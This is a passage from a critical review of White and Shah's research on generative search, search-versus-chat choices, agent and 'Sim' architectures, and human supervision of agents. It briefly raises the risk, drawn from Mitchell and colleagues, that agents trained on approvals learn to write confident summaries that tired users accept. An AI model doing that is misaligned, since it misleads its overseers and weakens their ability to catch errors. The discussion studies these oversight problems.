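White doesn't answer these critics directly, but some points in his article could serve as a reply. In the systems he describes, a search engine still finds the pages and the model writes from them. This addresses much of Shah and Bender's objection, though not all of it, since models still add claims that none of the retrieved pages support. White also presents assistants as a complement to ordinary search, so people who want links can still get them. And if anything like half of web searches go unanswered, as Microsoft estimates, leaving search as it was would also have drawbacks.

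White requires that publishers can "still generate returns". Payments or a share of advertising income could provide those returns even if users never click through to the publishers' sites. He mentions new business models and advertisements beside answers, but he doesn't propose a way to pay the people whose pages the answers use.

White says least about the power of the companies that run the search engines. He mentions government directives and legislation only in a closing list of other areas to consider. These companies can choose to provide or remove visible queries, adjustable answers and requests for permission.

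## Later papers with Chirag Shah: choosing between search and chat, and trusting agents

White's 2023 article is mostly about what an assistant should show people who are already using it. In two 2024 papers, he and Chirag Shah considered the earlier decisions of whether to use an assistant for a task and how much of the task to hand over.

### Search, chat or both

By 2024 search engines offered both links and a chatbot, but they did little to help people move between the two. In *Panmodal Information Interaction*, Shah and White (2024) propose systems that offer search and chat, help people switch partway through a task, and combine the two when neither is enough alone. They call search and chat "modalities", or ways of interacting with information, and use "panmodal" for systems that support several.

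One person they surveyed said that for a work report, a search engine could find good examples and a chatbot could write a draft. For the holiday in Paris, chat might draft the four-day plan and search might provide this month's opening hours. The system would suggest which to use at each step, or choose for the traveller.

A system that chooses between search and chat could help people calibrate their trust if it sent them to the sources whenever a language model was likely to be wrong. But Shah and White would base the choice on the person's preferences and the kind of task, and they don't mention the risk of error as a factor. They also worry that showing a generated answer and ordinary results on the same page can overwhelm people. It may, but it also shows other sources to people who wouldn't have looked for them.

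### What people said they would use

Shah and White surveyed a few hundred US crowdworkers about their use of search and chat. After removing bots and poor responses, they analysed the remaining 130. Respondents said which modality they would find most appropriate for each of six tasks.

| Task | Search | Chat | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a holiday | 61% | 28% | 6% | 5% |
| Finding out about an upcoming event | 58% | 11% | 29% | 2% |
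| Learning a new skill | 31% | 23% | 41% | 5% |
| Diagnosing medical symptoms | 28% | 30% | 30% | 12% |
| Explaining photosynthesis | 17% | 55% | 24% | 5% |
| Writing a work report | 15% | 60% | 20% | 5% |

People tended to prefer search for holidays and events, and chat for explanations and writing. They split almost evenly on medical symptoms. Nearly a third would have used chat alone for these, although participants in the 2023 workshop thought a wrong answer could do serious harm in areas such as health.

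Shah and White write that people prefer chat for learning tasks such as picking up a new skill, but more of their respondents chose search (31%) than chat (23%). The gap is only about 40 people to 30, which could easily be due to chance, and the largest group chose both. For anyone who shares White's worry about learning, the figures are more reassuring than the text, because 72% of respondents would have used search for at least part of the task. Only 41% would have done so for photosynthesis, which a chatbot can explain in one answer.

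### Staying in chat

The survey also asked about tasks people had actually done. Those who started with search were about as likely to stay there as to move to chat, while those who started with chat were much less likely to move to search. Shah and White attribute this to chat's direct answers, which leave less need to explore further, and to people's ability to reshape their requests until they get what they want.

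That may be right, but someone who has accepted a wrong answer also sees no reason to move to search. Respondents reported where they started and ended up, but nobody checked whether the answers they got were correct, so the data can't distinguish satisfied users from misled ones.

Other research suggests that both kinds exist. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Yazan and colleagues review, people with access to AI checked facts significantly less. Participants in a study by Mayerhofer and colleagues often trusted chat too much, and *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) reports that they were more inclined to use it for later tasks once they had seen what it did well.

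*The New Shape of Search* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) used browsing records from volunteers in the United States and Britain during February 2026. On average, 34.1% of a person's sessions with a chatbot such as ChatGPT included no visit to any other website, compared with 19.5% of the same people's search sessions. Iannelli and Ai, who work at the company Scrunch AI, don't disclose how many people they followed, and they didn't see what anyone asked. Some of the chatbot sessions without a visit to another website may have been requests that didn't call for one, such as polishing an email.

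In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) found that sessions in which people used only a chatbot were rare, and that people visited a larger number of different websites after they began using language models. Their long-run browsing data end in 2024, so habits may have changed since. Neither study's data show whether people visited a site to check an answer or for some other reason.

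Switching to search doesn't guarantee that people will check information well, either. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024), in which people who searched online to evaluate false or misleading news became 18–22% more likely to rate it as true. A system that helps people switch would therefore also need to lead them to good sources.

Some evidence supports combining search and chat. *Can You Tell Me?* describes a study in which an interface with both led to more learning immediately after the task, even though people interacted with fewer search results. Many of them used the chat to avoid searching.

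Shah and White also sorted respondents' open-ended comments into a table of the uses and problems of search and chat. The table lists biased or misleading information as one of the problems with search. It lists four problems with chat, including failure to follow instructions and limited creativity, but not false answers.

This omission makes the table a poor guide for choosing between search and chat, because it includes a warning about misleading search results but none about misleading chatbots. It doesn't show that the chatbots were accurate, or that respondents thought they were. People who believed a wrong answer wouldn't have reported it as an error, and Shah and White may have grouped complaints about accuracy under a broader heading, such as difficulty with complex queries. Respondents also gave trustworthy, verified sources as a reason to use search, which may have indirectly expressed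 doubts about chat.

### The version of 2025

White and Shah dropped the survey figures from *Panmodal Information Interaction* when they revised the paper for publication in April 2025. They kept most of their advice about which tasks suit search and which suit chat, but they now write that people "may" prefer one or the other. The wording is more cautious, but the advice has less evidence behind it.

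In the new version, White and Shah fill the gap in the old table. They warn that generative AI is prone to producing nonsensical or inaccurate output, so "sole reliance" on its answers is inadvisable. They add that generated answers can give people fewer opportunities to learn, and that doing a job by hand can bring learning, critical thinking and satisfaction. They would fully hand a task to AI only if they could be confident of success and people really didn't want to do it themselves, as with "laborious chores not joyful creative acts".

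This rule is stricter than the passage in the 2024 article that lets agents act when their uncertainty is low, because it also depends on what the person wants. But it would still allow a language model to write a student's essay if the student didn't want to write it and the model was almost certain to do it well, even though the student would learn nothing. White and Shah's remark about the benefits of manual work suggests that they would object to this.

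The revision also describes future systems that would need only a short request, or none, when they know enough about the person and the situation. That would save effort, but it would give people fewer chances to say what they want. White and Shah also point out that using ordinary search for simple tasks would cut costs. A company that chooses the modality for its users may therefore pick the one that is cheaper to run, even when another would serve them better.

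### Agents, Sims and Assistants

Shah and White (2024), in *Agents Are Not Enough*, define an agent as a program that takes instructions or preferences from a user and carries out tasks for her. They write that agents by definition "remove agency from a user" to save her time and effort. This is blunter than White's earlier claim that more automation need not mean less control. Shah and White add that the losses in user agency and learning "are not well understood".

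They mainly argue that better technology alone won't make agents succeed. Agents have existed in some form since the 1950s, and Shah and White think most disappointed because they were too narrow, too brittle or too hard to coordinate. Even if engineers fixed those problems, people would still need reasons to use agents and to trust them.

Shah and White define an agent's value as its perceived benefit minus its perceived cost, which includes lost time and privacy. Because these are perceptions, someone who underestimates how often an agent makes mistakes will also underestimate its cost, so an agent that people trust too much will seem more valuable than it is.

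They write that letting agents handle bank transactions or important decisions will require stronger scrutiny and "well-placed trust", which agents must earn gradually through accuracy and transparency. This comes close to calibrated trust, closer than anything in White's 2023 article. But trust earned on one task may not be well placed on another. An agent that has booked restaurants for a year without a mistake hasn't shown that it can safely move money between accounts.

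Shah and White propose an arrangement with three kinds of program:

- **Agents** each do one narrow job, such as booking hotels.
- **Sims** are models of the user, built from her profile, preferences and behaviour. Each Sim captures one side of her life and has its own privacy settings, and it can deal with agents on her behalf.
- **The Assistant** talks to the user directly and knows her well. It creates and manages the Sims and calls on agents when it needs them.

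In the Paris example, the traveller asks her Assistant for a four-day trip in May. The Assistant passes the job to a travel Sim, which has information on her budget and whether her child likes museums. When the hotel agent asks whether she would prefer a cheap room or a refundable one, the Sim answers for her, and she may never learn that the question came up.

### When a Sim answers for the user

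Shah and White want a Sim to model the user "so the user does not have to keep intervening". That is reasonable, because an agent that asks about everything saves no time. But some interventions let the user stop a mistake, and a Sim could remove those along with the ones that only supply information.

The Assistant is supposed to manage the Sims "with the supervision of the user". Shah and White don't say whether the user would supervise only the information a Sim holds about her or also what it agrees to on her behalf. This matters for White's rule that agents take control only with permission, because if a Sim's consent counted as the user's, an agent could follow the rule without ever asking her.

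A Sim is also a weak check on the Assistant that made it. If the Assistant has wrongly inferred that the traveller always wants the cheapest room, it may build that mistake into the Sim, which will then approve the cheapest room. The traveller would have noticed the mistake, and she might also have changed her mind on seeing a better hotel beside a playground, a preference that isn't in any record of her past behaviour.

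A designer could keep most of the benefit by leaving a few questions to the traveller. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents ask 40 questions while booking the trip, and the Sim has a 95% chance of answering each one as she would. It will get two wrong on average. If five of the questions commit her to money she can't get back, more than one trip in five will include at least one costly mistake. She can prevent these mistakes by answering those five herself and leaving the other 35 to the Sim.

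The 95% is optimistic if current user simulators are a guide. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) compares simulated users with real ones working on software with an AI agent. One simulator wrote messages containing code 3.46 times as often as real users did. A real user complained that the program was "just like not updating", while the simulated user pointed out a programming mistake and proposed fixes. The simulator was not one person's Sim, so this isn't a direct test of Shah and White's idea, but it does show that a stand-in can give an agent instructions the real person would never have thought of.

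A fairer test would compare the Sim's results with the person's own. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a standard from Jarrett and colleagues (2025), under which an AI representative must reach the same group outcome the person would have reached. Jarrett and colleagues showed that it was feasible to train language models for this in discussions aimed at consensus. For a travel Sim, researchers could have people plan a trip themselves, have their Sims plan the same trip, and count the bookings that differ. A Sim that passed would have predicted the traveller's choices, but she might still have wanted to make some of them herself.

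### From answers to actions

White went further towards agents that act in *From Search Engines to Action Engines* (Nath, White and colleagues, 2025), which describes a progression from search results to generated answers, with "task completion" as the next frontier. In an interview with *Communications of the ACM* that year, he explained that search engines show a ranked list, often of ten links, because people can read only so much, but a language model could process thousands or even millions of documents and wouldn't need the ranking. He said this raises questions about how to design search systems whose main audience is no longer human.

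One such question is how people would check the results. White's 2023 remedies depend on a person being able to follow a link and read the page. Nobody can review a million documents, so a system designed for machine readers would have to show the user the few that matter. Actions also need a different kind of check, because the traveller can look up a museum's opening hours after reading an answer but has to catch a wrong hotel booking before the agent pays for it.

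In *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models*, Shneiderman (2026) quotes a message that White sent him after a conference in spring 2026. White wrote that a key question was how to keep people at the centre of advances in AI: "empowered, in control, learning, and able to benefit from what automation makes possible". He found the question especially interesting now that AI can take on long, complex tasks. White restates his concerns of 2023 in the message but doesn't propose an answer.

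Shneiderman, the computer scientist White had cited for the view that automation and human control can go together, does propose a design. He thinks the word "agent" encourages people to see computers as human. He would put a panel of buttons, menus and sliders beside the box where people type their requests, so that they could recognise options instead of thinking of them. A traveller who might not think to type "refundable rooms only" could tick a box for it. The panel would help her state her wishes, but it wouldn't show her whether the agent had followed them, and Shneiderman reports no test of the design.

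Shah has become more critical of the technology than his papers with White suggest. When Shneiderman called AI "just a tool", Shah replied that AI systems, unlike a hammer, change what people believe they know and weaken their motivation to learn. He wrote that this happens because companies deploy them as if they had agency.

### How well people supervise agents

White's permission rule assumes that people will think before they say yes. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review research on automation and argue that people often won't. Agents ask for approval so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. Agents also produce plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan exactly.

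Mitchell and colleagues add that supervision gets harder with time. They draw on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. If developers train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that tired people will accept. White's proposal that assistants learn from users' gratitude carries a similar risk.

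This is a position paper, and some of its evidence is preliminary or self-reported. Much of it comes from programmers, who may supervise agents for hours at a time, whereas the traveller books one holiday. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise. White's 2013 study of health questions is another reason to doubt the objection, since people still often settled on wrong answers after years of using search engines.

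The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose include limiting what an agent may do without approval, reviewing related actions in one batch, and asking people to record their own view before they see the agent's. Employers could also plant known errors to see whether supervisors catch them, rotate staff, and have them practise without AI. Mitchell and colleagues don't test these measures, and they cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

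Several of the measures need an employer to organise them, which fits how organisations have used agents so far. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 92.5% of the deployed agents it covers mainly serve people rather than other software, and that more than half mainly serve an organisation's own employees. The human user commonly makes the final decision or checks the result, and is often an expert, such as a nurse using an agent that handles insurance authorisations.

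The traveller has no such training, and nobody will rotate her to another task when her attention drops. She could still use limits and batch review. She could let a Sim settle the small questions, then review the flights, hotel and tickets together before the agent pays for anything, with the non-refundable items at the top. She would probably give more attention to one such request than to a dozen separate prompts, and it would still meet White's condition that agents ask permission before taking control.
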